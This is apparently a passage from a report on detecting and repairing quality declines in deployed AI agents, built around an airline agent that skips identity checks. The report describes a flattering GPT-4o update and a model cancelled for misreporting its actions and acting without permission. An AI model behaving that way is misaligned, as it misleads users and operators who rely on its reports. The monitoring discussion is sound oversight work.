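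*An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026) objects to counting remaining defects, because a bug that nobody triggers matters less than one that many users meet. This objection applies less to the retailer's estimate, which counts failed tasks rather than distinct bugs, so a fault that affects 50 customers counts 50 times. But the estimate covers only the period the detectors examined, and next month's customers may make different requests.

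Given these difficulties, the estimate is best treated as a minimum when the two detectors read the same transcripts. An estimate that a third of failures go unseen gives the operator good reason to improve its detectors, but a low estimate is much weaker evidence that few failures are being missed.

### How companies monitor their agents

People still do most of this work. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed practitioners between April and November 2025. Of the 31 survey respondents who had deployed agents and described their evaluation methods, 74% used human review, 52% an LLM judge and 42% rule-based checks. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no set of test tasks with expected answers and relied on user feedback, production monitoring and comparing versions in live use. All the interviewed teams that used an LLM judge combined it with human review.

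Surveys by software vendors found similar results. In LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering*, human review (59.8%) was more common than LLM judges (53.3%), and 44.8% of organisations ran evaluations on live traffic. The monitoring company Dynatrace surveyed 919 senior leaders for a 2026 report. According to APMdigest, the report found that people verified 69% of agents' decisions, 47% of organisations reviewed outputs by hand, and 41% monitored for drift or anomalies.

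Elastic, which sells monitoring software, found that 85% of organisations planned to monitor their language-model applications, but only 8% had finished setting this up. *New Monte Carlo Research* (Sekuj, 2026) reports a 2026 survey of 260 builders and managers, which concluded that two-thirds of organisations release agents before they are ready to support them. Informal evaluation also remains common. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) lists unstructured "vibe checks" among ten ways practitioners evaluate their products, and some practitioners described conventional automated metrics as "bordering on useless".

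These figures are rough. The vendors sell products to fill the gaps their surveys report, and the field study drew heavily on its researchers' professional contacts. The surveys also covered different groups of people and used different questions, so the gap between 74% and 47% for human review may not mean much. More importantly, the figures show which methods companies use, not how many failures those methods catch. A company where one person reads ten transcripts a month would count as using human review, and so would one that audits a random sample every day.

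### Limits on reading customers' conversations

Nearly all the better methods require someone to read what customers wrote. In Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues' survey, 69% of agents retrieved confidential data. One team, whose agent handles medical records, had a contract that barred the model provider from training on those records. Such a contract doesn't cover which of the company's staff may read a conversation, or whether the company may send it to a judge at a second provider.

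The operator can reduce the exposure by starting with checks that don't use message text. A program can detect a skipped identity check using only the names and order of the tool calls and a code for each customer. Measuring hand-off rates and repeat contacts doesn't require message text either. Staff then have to read only the flagged conversations and a random sample.

The random sample is the hardest part to justify to customers, because most of the conversations in it went well. Many companies may prefer to read only the conversations users submit as feedback, a rule that slowed Anthropic's engineers in summer 2025. But those conversations can't show how often the agent fails, since people mostly submit the ones that annoyed them. Asking every customer for consent is better, though the people who agree may bring different requests from those who refuse. A small random sample with a short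 retention period and few readers intrudes less than a judge that reads everything, and at low failure rates it also gives a more trustworthy estimate.

Removing personal details helps, but it can hide the failure. If software deletes every name from a transcript, a grader can't tell whether the agent refunded the right person. Giving each person one made-up name and using it throughout avoids this. Cutting messages short can also hide information a checker needs. In Im's study, a second model had to approve each change to the database, but it received only the first 800 characters of each message. It rejected one valid change to an order five times, mostly because the confirmation that the order was still pending began at character 950.

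## From alert to repair

Suppose the airline's agent fails seven of its 52 scheduled tests, five of them on the identity check before a cancellation. The alarm threshold is six failures. An unchanged agent reaches it about once every three weeks, so the airline first has to find out whether this is a false alarm.

### Confirming the alert and finding who is affected

The test software immediately reruns the suite seven times and counts 45 failures, well above the airline's threshold of 28 for alerting a person. At nine o'clock an engineer reads the failed transcripts to catch problems that reruns can't, such as a judge that has become stricter or a test still based on last month's policy.

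The engineer then searches the live traces for cancellations without an identity check. The airline handles about 1,300 cancellations a day, and the share without a check jumped from 0.2% to 8% at 14:00 on Saturday. Nearly all of the increase came from bookings with a frequent-flyer number, which make up a fifth of cancellations. The agent skipped the check for 40% of these bookings. By 09:00 on Tuesday, about 290 customers had cancelled without a check.

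This breakdown narrows the search for a cause and lets the airline restrict only the affected work. Engineers can also split failures by language, time of day, and model or harness version, but if they try 20 splits, one is likely to look suspicious by chance. They can safely act on a 200-fold difference like this one, but a doubling in a small group may be due to chance.

### Finding the cause by reverting changes

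Three things have changed since Thursday. Someone edited the system prompt on Friday, the booking-lookup tool began returning an extra field called "customer_match" on Saturday, and the airline moved to a newer model version on Monday. The Sunday and Monday test runs passed because their mock responses lacked the new field, which an engineer added to them on Monday afternoon.

The airline now reverts one change at a time and runs its ten identity tests five times with each configuration.

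| Configuration | Failures in 50 runs |
|---|---|
| Current | 21 |
| Friday's prompt edit reverted | 19 |
| Saturday's lookup field reverted | 0 |
| Monday's model version reverted | 22 |

The agent failed because it treated the lookup field as proof of identity, but the field shows only that the name on the booking matches the frequent-flyer account.

Finding a cause usually takes far fewer runs than detecting a decline, because the engineers already know which tests fail. If a test fails 40% of the time, six passes in a row after a revert would happen only about 5% of the time if the revert had fixed nothing. Engineers still have to rerun the current configuration alongside the others, because tests chosen because they failed tend to do better the next time even if nothing has changed.

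Two changes may also cause a failure only in combination. Reverting either one then fixes the failure, but adding either one alone to the old configuration doesn't reproduce it. OpenAI had this problem in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, made it flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that each part of the update had looked beneficial separately. It is therefore safer to start from the faulty configuration and remove parts of it, as Anthropic did in April 2026 when it deleted lines from Claude Code's system prompt one at a time. If each of two changes can cause the failure by itself, the airline has to revert both before the failure stops.

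If the failures continue with everything reverted, the remaining possible causes are the judge and the provider. Regrading last week's transcripts will reveal a change in the judge. A fault at the provider is harder to identify because, as Chishti and colleagues point out, an outsider can't easily distinguish new weights from new safety policies, altered servers or chance. Sending the same requests to the same model on another company's cloud can help. According to *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, two of Anthropic's three faults in summer 2025 did not affect other clouds, so this comparison could have exposed them.

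The provider's first answer may not be conclusive. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reports that Anthropic initially implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) argues that developers need information during an incident, not only an explanation weeks later. Until providers supply that information, operators have to rely on their own tests.

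### Restoring service

The airline shouldn't wait for a diagnosis before it protects customers. Late on the Sunday after the GPT-4o update, OpenAI reduced much of the harm by changing ChatGPT's system prompt, and it began a full rollback on Monday. In 2025 Anthropic rolled back a change to Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although its engineers had not managed to reproduce the fault in that model.

Operators can roll back a prompt or setting in minutes if they have kept the old version. They can roll back only changes they control, and an old prompt may not suit a new model or tool. Rolling back a model takes longer. OpenAI took about 24 hours to do so because it wanted to keep the service stable during the switch.

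**Pinning** means requesting a specific dated version of a model instead of a general name that the provider can redirect to a newer version. It prevents unannounced upgrades, but the provider can still change the servers, routing and software that run the pinned version. Providers also eventually withdraw old versions, which forces operators to switch on the provider's schedule. Pinning a harness can also preserve a fault. Anthropic fixed Claude Code's lost-reasoning bug in version 2.1.101, so a company that had pinned an earlier, affected version would have kept the bug.

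A **fallback** is a second model that takes over when the first one fails. It should come from another provider, because models from one provider often fail together. Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2025) describes a routing mistake that disrupted Opus 4.5 and the Sonnet models for 78 minutes. In June 2026, about 10% of requests to all Sonnet and Opus models failed for 37 minutes, according to *Elevated errors across many models* (2026). *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) reports that three of Anthropic's models failed together that September.

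A fallback is less useful against a small decline. If the main model's pass rate has dropped from 95% to 92% and the fallback's is 90%, switching makes the airline's service worse. The airline can only know this if it regularly runs the same tests on the fallback.

**Handing work to staff** is safe, but at eight minutes each, 1,300 cancellations a day would occupy about 25 people. The frequent-flyer cancellations alone would occupy five, so it makes sense to find out who is affected first.

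Suspending the agent stops its useful work as well as the harm. Pan and colleagues recommend a response that grows with the severity of the risk: extra logging, pausing the task, asking a human to confirm, blocking the action and finally isolating the system. They also recommend that every action with an outside effect pass through a separate checker that the agent cannot disable. The airline could use such a checker to block frequent-flyer cancellations while the agent continues to answer questions and process other bookings.

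### Correcting finished work

After restoring service, the airline still has to use the traces to list the 290 customers whose bookings the agent cancelled, and find out which requests came from the account holder. Most of them probably did, and the airline can settle many cases by messaging the contact details on file. Staff can reinstate a wrongly cancelled booking if the seat is still free, but they may not be able to recover a refund that went to a stranger's card.

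The faulty agent should not do this work. A script that does it needs to record each booking it has handled, so that a second run doesn't pay the same compensation again. An agent with a long-term memory may also have saved wrong conclusions, such as a note that a customer is verified, and a rollback would not remove these.

Providers can rarely repair their users' work. After the spring 2026 faults, Anthropic reset the usage limits of all Claude Code subscribers, but subscribers had to find and fix any bad code themselves.

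The airline then adds a test in which the lookup returns "customer_match" and the customer has not answered a security question. It should first run this test on the faulty version, because if that version passes, the test doesn't reproduce the problem. The airline also has to fix the causes of the three-day delay, which include out-of-date mocks.

A repair also needs checking in live use. During the June 2026 outage, Anthropic announced a fix at 18:00 UTC and reported 15 minutes later that two models still had errors. Silent failures take longer to rule out. To be 95% confident that fewer than one cancellation in 500 still skips the check, the airline needs about 1,500 consecutive cancellations without a skipped check, which is a little more than a day of traffic.

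### Automatic prompt repair

Repair software could probably have fixed the airline's prompt before noon by adding a sentence saying that "customer_match" does not prove identity. At 104 unchecked cancellations a day, about two more failures would occur during PRISM's median repair time of 27 minutes, compared with about 220 during the 2.1 days of manual work. Fast repair matters most when the operator can't revert a change made by the provider.

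A repair loop can report success when it has repaired nothing. Suppose the agent's pass rate has fallen to 92%, and the software tries ten edits that have no effect. After each edit, the agent has about a 20% chance of passing at least 50 of the 52 tests by luck. The chance that this happens at least once in the ten tries is about 90%, and the software would then report that it had restored the agent to 96%.

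An edit can also fix the tested behaviour and damage something else. Anthropic's human-written word limits for Claude Code passed several weeks of testing before a broader set of tests revealed the harm. Software that approves its own edits using 52 tests would be even less likely to detect such damage.

Patches can also hide a deeper fault, as Anthropic's token-selection workaround did until August 2025. A prompt with 20 automatic patches may contain several such workarounds, and nobody will know which ones are safe to delete.

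It seems reasonable to let software draft such patches, provided that a person approves them and a third of the tests stay out of the repair loop. Someone should also try removing each patch on a set date. For the identity check, a few lines of code that make the cancellation tool reject unverified requests are better than any wording.

### Staged releases and soak periods

In a staged, or canary, release of an agent, the operator should assign each customer, rather than each message, to a version so that a conversation doesn't switch versions halfway.

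Suppose the online retailer, which handles 10,000 tasks a day, releases a version that raises the failure rate from 2% to 3%. If the retailer knows the outcome of every task and accepts a 5% false-alarm rate, it needs the following time to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

| Share on the new version | Time needed | Tasks on the new version | Extra failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14 days | 1,400 | 14 |
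| 5% | 3 days | 1,500 | 15 |
| 10% | 1.6 days | 1,600 | 16 |
| 50% | 14 hours | 3,000 | 30 |

A small decline takes nine times as long to detect in a 1% release as in a 10% release, and does almost as much harm. The 1% release is more useful for limiting the harm from severe failures. If the new version fails on every task and the team takes an hour to stop it, a 1% release affects about four customers and a 50% release about 200. A sensible plan is therefore to spend a few hours at 1% and then about two days at 10%.

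These times are optimistic. With an LLM judge that catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 3% of correct tasks, the wait at 10% grows from 1.6 days to about five days. A company with only 500 tasks a day would need a month even with perfect grading, so it has to rely more on tests before release.

A soak period is the minimum time a version must spend at one stage, even if its results look good, because some faults take time to appear. For example, a release stage of less than an hour could not have revealed Claude Code's lost-reasoning bug. If the retailer detects faults from customers coming back with the same problem, the soak has to last several days.

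Neither precaution helps if the operator measures the wrong thing. OpenAI tried its GPT-4o update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. It released the update based on the user results, even though users naturally rate a flattering model well.

### The incident record

Reliability engineers organise repairs through a failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system, or FRACAS. Staff report every failure in a standard form, analysts find its cause, and someone corrects it. The incident stays open until later records show that the correction worked. Pan and colleagues propose the same loop for agents and list what each record should link. The airline's record might look like this.

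| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Failure and severity | Cancellation without an identity check; high |
| Exposure | 3,600 cancellations, Saturday 14:00 to Tuesday 09:00 |
| Configuration | Versions of the model, prompt, tools and policy |
| Trace | Data retrieved, tool calls, memory changes, permission checks |
| Human actions | Mocks updated on Monday; cancellations blocked on Tuesday |
| Outside effects | 290 bookings cancelled and refunded |
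| Detection | First alert at 06:00 on Tuesday, confirmed at 09:00; latency 67 hours |
| Cause | Agent read "customer_match" as proof of identity |
| Correction | Cancellation tool now refuses unverified requests |
| Result | Skipped checks per 1,000 cancellations, before and after |

Pan and colleagues accept incident stories that lack exposure figures as evidence about causes, but not about failure rates. Most provider postmortems lack these figures, which limits what readers can learn from them.

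The new rule in the cancellation tool stops unchecked cancellations, so their count drops to zero even if the agent still tries to make them. The airline should therefore record the blocked attempts too, because a rise in those would be an early sign of drift.

### Who is on call

The people who wrote the prompt, the team that runs the booking system, the provider or the managers who set the refund policy may be responsible for an agent's failure. An alert can easily reach the wrong team first, as happened with some of Microsoft's AI incidents. The airline can avoid much of this by naming one person per shift who owns every agent alert until someone else accepts it. That person needs permission to block a tool or suspend the agent without asking. They must also be able to reach someone who knows the policy, since an engineer may not know whether a particular refund was wrong.

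Few agent alerts justify waking anybody. Skipped identity checks do, but an endpoint alarm or a two-point fall in the test score can wait until morning. The six-failure rule raises 1.6 false alarms a day across 35 agents. At 45 minutes each, dismissing them would take 36 hours a month, and people would soon stop reading them. Automatic reruns avoid nearly all of this work. Operators should also group alerts by cause, because one change at the provider can trigger alerts for all 35 agents at once.

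Pan and colleagues suggest tracking both the burden of false alarms and the number of serious actions the monitors missed. A team that tracks only false alarms can improve its figures by raising every threshold.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI changed

After the faults of summer 2025, Anthropic replaced the approximate token-selection method with an exact one, which was slightly less efficient. It added a test for unexpected characters to its release process and developed more sensitive evaluations. It also promised to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers and to build better tools for investigating user reports.

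The next round of complaints, in spring 2026, gave mixed evidence on whether these measures worked. Anthropic says it could immediately confirm that its API and model servers were unaffected, possibly because of the new monitoring. But the faults this time were in Claude Code's harness, and the company's evaluations did not reproduce them at first.

Anthropic's second set of remedies focused on the harness. More of its staff would use the same build as the public, and every system prompt change would go through a broad set of tests for each model. Changes that might make the model less capable would also get soak periods and gradual releases. The company improved its automated code review after an experiment in which Opus 4.7, given the relevant code, found the lost-reasoning bug and Opus 4.6 did not. The experiment covered only one known bug, so it doesn't show how many others the reviewer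 would find or how often it would raise a false alarm.

Later outages provide little evidence of whether the April remedies worked. In June and September 2026, Anthropic posted its first public notice of each outage within about seven minutes of its start. Requests during those outages failed with visible errors, which ordinary monitoring has long been able to catch. The remedies were for declines that produce no errors, and a period without a public report of such a decline could mean either that none occurred or that one occurred and nobody found it.

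OpenAI promised in May 2025 to treat deception, unreliability, poor personality and similar problems as reasons to block a release, even when user tests looked good. It also planned to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to expert testers and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. These measures concerned new models and did not prevent the Codex program from being shipped with the missing-settings fault that October.

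The evidence that the promise affected model releases is better. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Pearl's *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (2026) describes two regressions. The model was not always honest about which actions it had taken, and it sometimes went ahead without asking permission. Both would cause silent failures in a customer's agent. In May 2025 OpenAI said it used its deception tests mostly to track progress and not to block launches, so its practice seems to have changed.

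One cancelled release can't show how many smaller regressions still get through. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, also described a trade-off between keeping a model within its instructions and stopping it from giving up too easily. An operator that moves to a more cautious model should therefore test whether its agent now abandons tasks it used to finish.

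## What late detection costs a business, and who pays

The airline's agent cancelled about 290 bookings without an identity check in the 67 hours before anyone recognised the fault. Whether the airline should pay for faster detection depends on how much each day of delay costs.

### A model of the loss

A rough estimate of the loss from one decline is

expected loss = tasks per day × added failure rate × loss per failure × days until detected and repaired + cost of correcting past work

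Suppose the failure rate of the online retailer's agent rises from 2% to 4%. At 10,000 tasks a day, that means 200 extra failures a day. If each costs $10 on average in staff time, vouchers and lost sales, the retailer loses $2,000 a day. If the retailer takes three days to notice the problem and one more to fix it, it loses $8,000, not counting the cost of correcting past work.

The cost of correction depends mainly on how easily the retailer can find the failed tasks. It handled 40,000 tasks in those four days. Reading all of them at a minute each would take 667 hours and cost $20,000 at $30 an hour, which is more than the failures cost. An LLM judge that catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 3% of correct tasks would flag about 2,400 tasks. Reading those would cost about $1,200 but would leave a fifth of the failures uncorrected. If the fault leaves a clear mark in the traces, as the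 skipped identity check did, a search finds nearly every case for almost no money.

The loss per failure is usually the least certain number in the formula. A company can estimate it by taking 50 failed tasks from a few months ago and checking whether the customer came back with the same problem, how much the company refunded, and whether the customer ordered again.

### The best interval between runs

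Frequent test runs cost more but find declines sooner. Let *T* be the number of days between runs, *c* the cost of a run, *λ* (lambda) the average number of declines per day, and *ℓ* the loss per day while a decline goes undetected. If every run detects any decline that has begun, the average delay is *T*/2, and the total cost per day is

*c*/*T* + *λℓT*/2

The first term falls as the interval gets longer and the second rises. The total is lowest where its slope is zero, so −*c*/*T*² + *λℓ*/2 = 0, which gives

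*T* = √(2*c*/(*λℓ*))

Repair time does not appear because it adds the same loss whatever the interval.

If a run costs $5 and an undetected decline costs $2,000 a day, as in the retailer's example, the best interval between runs is about 17 hours for an agent that declines once every 105 days. That rate is the only available figure for deployed agents, and it comes from Chaitanya and Gundakaram, whose daily runs raised seven alarms in 735 agent-days. For an agent that declines only once a year, the best interval is about 32 hours.

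Of the $5 allowed per run, about $1.56 goes to model fees, at three cents for each of 52 test conversations. If 4.5% of runs raise a false alarm and each takes an engineer 45 minutes at $60 an hour, false alarms add about $2 per run. The rest is for grading and keeping the tests up to date.

| Loss per day while undetected | Best interval at 7 declines in 735 agent-days | Best interval at one decline a year |
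|---|---|---|
| $20 | 7 days | 14 days |
| $200 | 2.3 days | 4.3 days |
| $2,000 | 17 hours | 32 hours |
| $20,000 | 5.5 hours | 10 hours |

The best test frequency rises with the square root of losses, so a company whose losses are 100 times as large should test only ten times as often. The total cost also changes little near the best interval. At the higher rate of declines, the 17-hour schedule costs $13.80 a day in tests and expected losses, while a daily run costs $14.52. At one decline a year, the figures are $7.40 for the 32-hour schedule and $7.74 for the daily run. In both cases, a daily run costs about 5% more than the minimum.

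This helps because the rate of declines is so uncertain. Even if all seven alarms were real, the 95% range for a count of seven is about 3 to 14, which puts the best interval between 12 and 28 hours. If none of them was real, the true rate is probably lower, and the best interval is longer than a day. Under the assumed costs, a daily run is a reasonable choice throughout this range. A daily run would be wasteful for an agent whose decline costs $20 a day and too infrequent for one that can lose $20,000.

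### When runs miss the decline

If each run detects a decline only with probability *d*, the mean delay is *T*(1/*d* − 1/2), and the best interval becomes

*T* = √(*c*/(*λℓ*(1/*d* − 1/2)))

For the airline's fall from a 95% to a 92% pass rate, *d* is about 23%, and the best interval drops from 17 hours to about six. But running the suite nearly four times a day would raise a false alarm for each agent about every six days instead of every three weeks, unless the airline reruns the suite after each bad result. Declines that are hard to detect tend to be small, so the loss per day is often lower, which lengthens the best interval again.

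Faults that no test covers lengthen the best interval between test runs. If the suite can detect only half of all declines, each run is worth half as much, and the best interval rises from 17 hours to 25.

To find the other half, the retailer has to write new tests. By the earlier calculation, a fault in 2% of its requests takes about 23 days to show up in the number of complaints. At $2,000 a day, that costs $46,000. A daily test that fails every time the fault is present would find it after half a day on average, at a cost of $1,000. Moving from a 24-hour schedule to the ideal 32-hour one saves 34 cents a day, or about $125 a year. A company with a few spare hours should use them to add tests for costly failures rather than to adjust the schedule.

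### Where the average misleads

The formula assigns the same cost to every failure, so it describes irreversible actions poorly. Even on the 17-hour schedule, a new fault continues for almost nine hours on average before a run finds it, which means about 70 failures at a rate of 200 a day. The retailer can tolerate 70 poor product recommendations, but if the failures are payments to the wrong people, it may never recover the money.

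Delaying an agent's action can help more than adding tests. The airline's daily run has a detection window of 27 hours for faults that make a test fail every time. If the airline held large refunds for 30 hours, it would learn of such a fault before paying the first wrong one. Honest customers would also wait about a day longer for their money, so the airline should probably hold only large or unusual refunds.

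An average of $10 can also hide rare large losses. Suppose that out of every 1,000 failures, 999 cost $1 each and one costs about $9,000. The average is still $10, and the expected loss over the retailer's 800 extra failures is still $8,000. But there is a 45% chance that none of the 800 is a $9,000 failure and the retailer loses only $800. Otherwise it loses at least $9,800. A retailer that estimated its losses from a single past incident could easily put them at a tenth of their true average.

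When a loss could threaten the company itself, the company should limit its worst loss rather than minimise its average loss. If it can survive a loss of $50,000 and its worst plausible fault costs $10,000 an hour, it has five hours to detect the fault and stop it. The square-root formula might give a longer interval between tests, but using that interval would risk a loss the company can't survive.

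Shared models cause a similar problem. If 35 agents each decline once every 105 days, independently of one another, one declines about every three days and costs $2,000 a day until somebody notices. If they all use the same model and decline together, the company has one incident every 105 days, which costs $70,000 a day until somebody notices. The long-run average cost is the same, but a $10,000 reserve could cover only the separate incidents.

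For the same reason, a second agent is a weaker safeguard than it seems. If an agent gets 5% of tasks wrong and an independent checker misses 5% of errors, only 0.25% of tasks should go wrong unnoticed. But Pan and colleagues cite recent experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so their failure rates can't be multiplied this way. In the worst case, the checker misses every error the agent makes, and 5% of tasks still go wrong unnoticed.

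Shared faults are at least easier to find. If the company spaces the 35 daily runs evenly, one happens every 41 minutes, and a collapse that affects every agent will show up after about 20 minutes on average, at no extra testing cost.

### What documented failures have cost

The best-known case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), is also one of the cheapest. It is a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. On 11 November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the date on their ticket, even if they had already travelled. It also linked to a page that stated the opposite.

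Moffatt bought two tickets for C$1,630.36 and applied for a refund on 17 November. After weeks of emails, Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot of the chatbot conversation on 5 February 2023. Three days later, 89 days after the conversation, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and wrote that the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. The airline had received the complaint within a week of the conversation, but its staff apparently didn't recognise it as a chatbot fault until they saw the screenshot.

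The tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that it was not liable for what its chatbot told customers, and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees, a total of C$812.02. Months of correspondence and a legal defence probably cost the airline more than that. The award also covered only one customer. If ten people a month had relied on the same answer during those 89 days, the refunds would have come to about C$19,000.

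Pan and colleagues mention a more expensive case from 2025, in which Deloitte Australia gave the government a report that cited nonexistent works and included an invented court quotation, both apparently produced by AI. Deloitte refunded part of the contract, which was worth about A$440,000. An academic at the University of Sydney spotted the errors within about two months of publication. The AI had helped write a document and was not an agent dealing with customers, but an outsider again found errors that the company's own review had missed.

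In June 2026 a court in Munich held Google directly liable for false statements in its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. *You can't blame the AI* (Heaton, 2026) reports that the summaries had linked two publishers to scams and subscription traps, although none of the cited sources made that connection. The court rejected Google's argument that users know AI can be wrong and can check the sources themselves. TechCentral's *Google on the hook for what its AI tells users, court rules* (2026) reports that the company will challenge the judgment, arguing that most summaries are accurate and the case concerns isolated errors. That argument did not persuade the court, and it would also be a weak defence for an airline, because a 98% success rate does not help customers in the other 2%.

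| Case | Published cost | Time to discovery | Drift? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Canada chatbot, 2022–2024 | C$812.02 | 89 days from the conversation to the airline's admission | No sign of it |
| Deloitte Australia report, 2025 | Part of a fee of about A$440,000 | Within about two months | No, wrong from the start |
| Google AI Overviews, 2026 | None | Not published | No sign of it |
| Claude Code's lost reasoning, 2026 | None, though some users cancelled subscriptions | 15 days to the fix | Yes |

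Only the last row is a case of drift, and it has no amount. Anthropic's and OpenAI's reports on the declines of 2025 and 2026 don't estimate what their customers lost either. Losses from drift may be harder to document because a fall in quality from 95% to 92% produces many small losses that nobody can tell apart from ordinary failures, while a false statement leaves a screenshot and a person who relied on it. The documented amounts therefore help estimate the loss per failure in the formula, but they can't show how much drift costs or how often it happens.

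A test that asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares and compared the reply with the airline's written policy would have found the error on the first run. Comparing the reply with last month's would never have found it if the chatbot had always given the same answer.

Survey evidence on how often tests miss customer-facing failures is weak. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on an August 2026 survey by the technology news site VentureBeat of 140 self-selected readers and panel members. Among respondents whose organisations test before release, 61% said that at least once in the previous 12 months, an agent or other language-model feature had passed its tests and then caused a failure that customers saw. This figure doesn't measure how many failures each organisation had or how serious they were, and it doesn't separate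 drift from faults present at release.

In the same survey, 56% of organisations that use autonomous agents let automated tests alone approve some changes to live systems or were working to allow it within a year, down from 75% in July. Only 32% already allowed it, for agents or changes they considered low-risk. The share that expected to keep human approval rose from 20% to 42%.

It is doubtful that companies changed their minds this much within a month. July's respondents were a separate group, and the share using OpenAI's evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% in the same month. Plumb points out that the fall also appeared among people with final say over AI purchases, from 88% to 61%, so a different mix of job roles doesn't fully explain it. But the two groups could also have differed in company size, industry or initial caution.

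### Provider contracts and insurance

When a model gets worse, the company that uses it usually pays. In service level agreements, cloud software providers typically promise a percentage of uptime and credit the customer's next bill if they miss it. A wrong answer returned with a success code normally counts as uptime. Standard terms also commonly disclaim any guarantee of accuracy and limit the provider's liability to roughly what the customer has paid.

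Even when a credit applies, it is small compared with the loss. At three cents a task, the retailer pays $9,000 a month for its model, so a 10% credit after an outage would be $900. The four-day decline in the example cost $8,000 and would have earned no credit, because every request received an answer. Terms differ and change, so an operator should check how its contract defines an error.

A large customer could try to negotiate a quality guarantee, but it would be hard to enforce. Proving a three-point decline takes many hundreds of test results, and the provider could still blame the customer's prompt. A promise to announce changes is easier to check, since endpoint monitoring costs a few dollars a year. Such a promise would also be more useful, because the customer could run its tests before or soon after the change instead of arguing about credits later.

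Insurance may cover some of the rest, but operators can't count on it. General liability policies mainly cover injury and damage to property, and most agent failures cause neither. Cyber insurance usually requires an attack or a data breach, so it usually doesn't cover losses from an agent that gets worse on its own. Professional liability insurance is a better fit, but a loss of C$812 would fall below the deductible, the part of a claim that the company pays itself, and many other small losses may too. Many policies also require prompt notice of anything that might lead to a claim, so a company that discovers a fault late may have trouble claiming for it.

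American Banker cites a report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re and MIT, which found that standard insurance policies leave significant gaps in cover for generative AI, and that US lawsuits related to the technology grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. The starting number was probably very small, because 2021 was before ChatGPT. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes courts, regulators and insurers as leaving businesses to pay for answers their chatbots invent.

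### Losses that customers absorb

Customers pay for failures that nobody reports. Suppose the retailer's agent starts refusing 100 valid refunds a day, worth $40 each. If 2% of those customers complain and get their money, the retailer pays out $80 a day and keeps $3,920 that it owes. The fault appears as a gain in the retailer's accounts. The loss per day in the formula is then negative, so the cheapest schedule is never to test for this fault.

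A company that uses the formula should therefore count its customers' losses as its own. This is fair to customers, and prudent because a court or regulator may later require the company to pay them back. But competition gives companies little reason to do so voluntarily. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) collects views from three workshops and 87 papers for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Some workshop participants said that AI makers and deployers have few requirements or incentives to worry about harm to other people, and that developers won't build monitoring features unless customers will pay for them.

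### Duties to monitor and report

The EU's AI Act comes closest to imposing a legal duty to monitor, but only for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit. An agent that cancels flights would not normally count as high-risk. Under the act, a system's provider is whoever puts it into service under their own name. A bank that builds a credit agent on OpenAI's model can therefore be that agent's provider and have the provider's duties.

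Article 72 requires providers to monitor their systems after release, and Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents to the national authorities. *Article 73* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) sets three time limits, all counted from the day the provider learns of the incident.

| Incident or guidance | Latest report | Clock starts |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act: serious incident in general | 15 days | When the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware |
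| AI Act: death of a person | 10 days | Same |
| AI Act: widespread infringement or disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Same |
| NIST monitoring report | None | No duty to report |
| US bank model-risk guidance | None | No duty to report |

Within these limits, the provider must report as soon as it has established that the system caused, or probably caused, the incident. It can send an incomplete report first and finish it later.

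Suppose a credit agent begins to reject applicants unlawfully on 1 March and the bank finds out on 20 May. If this counts as a serious incident, the general deadline for reporting it is 4 June, 15 days after the bank found out and 95 days after the harm began. If the bank had found the fault on 2 March, it would have had to report it by 17 March. Because the reporting period starts at discovery, a bank that detects a fault late can still meet the deadline, and the period may never start for a company that never checks its agent.

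The duty to monitor is supposed to close this gap. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that the European Commission considers it essential for providers to track and document relevant information before any incident occurs. The Commission's *AI Act* (2025) announced draft guidance on reporting in September 2025. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that the draft proposes lighter rules for sectors that already have equivalent duties, such as critical infrastructure. Companies in those sectors would report only violations of fundamental rights under Article 73, and everything else under their own sector's rules.

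Article 73 also limits how engineers can investigate the cause before they inform the authorities. They must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Reverting changes one at a time on the live agent could break this rule. Engineers can avoid this by keeping the faulty configuration and its logs, and experimenting on a copy.

The start date for these duties is less clear. The act's general start date was 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the European Union postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Articles 72 and 73 do not appear in the postponement. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks such rules, lists 2 August 2026 as the start date for both duties for AI in certain regulated products.

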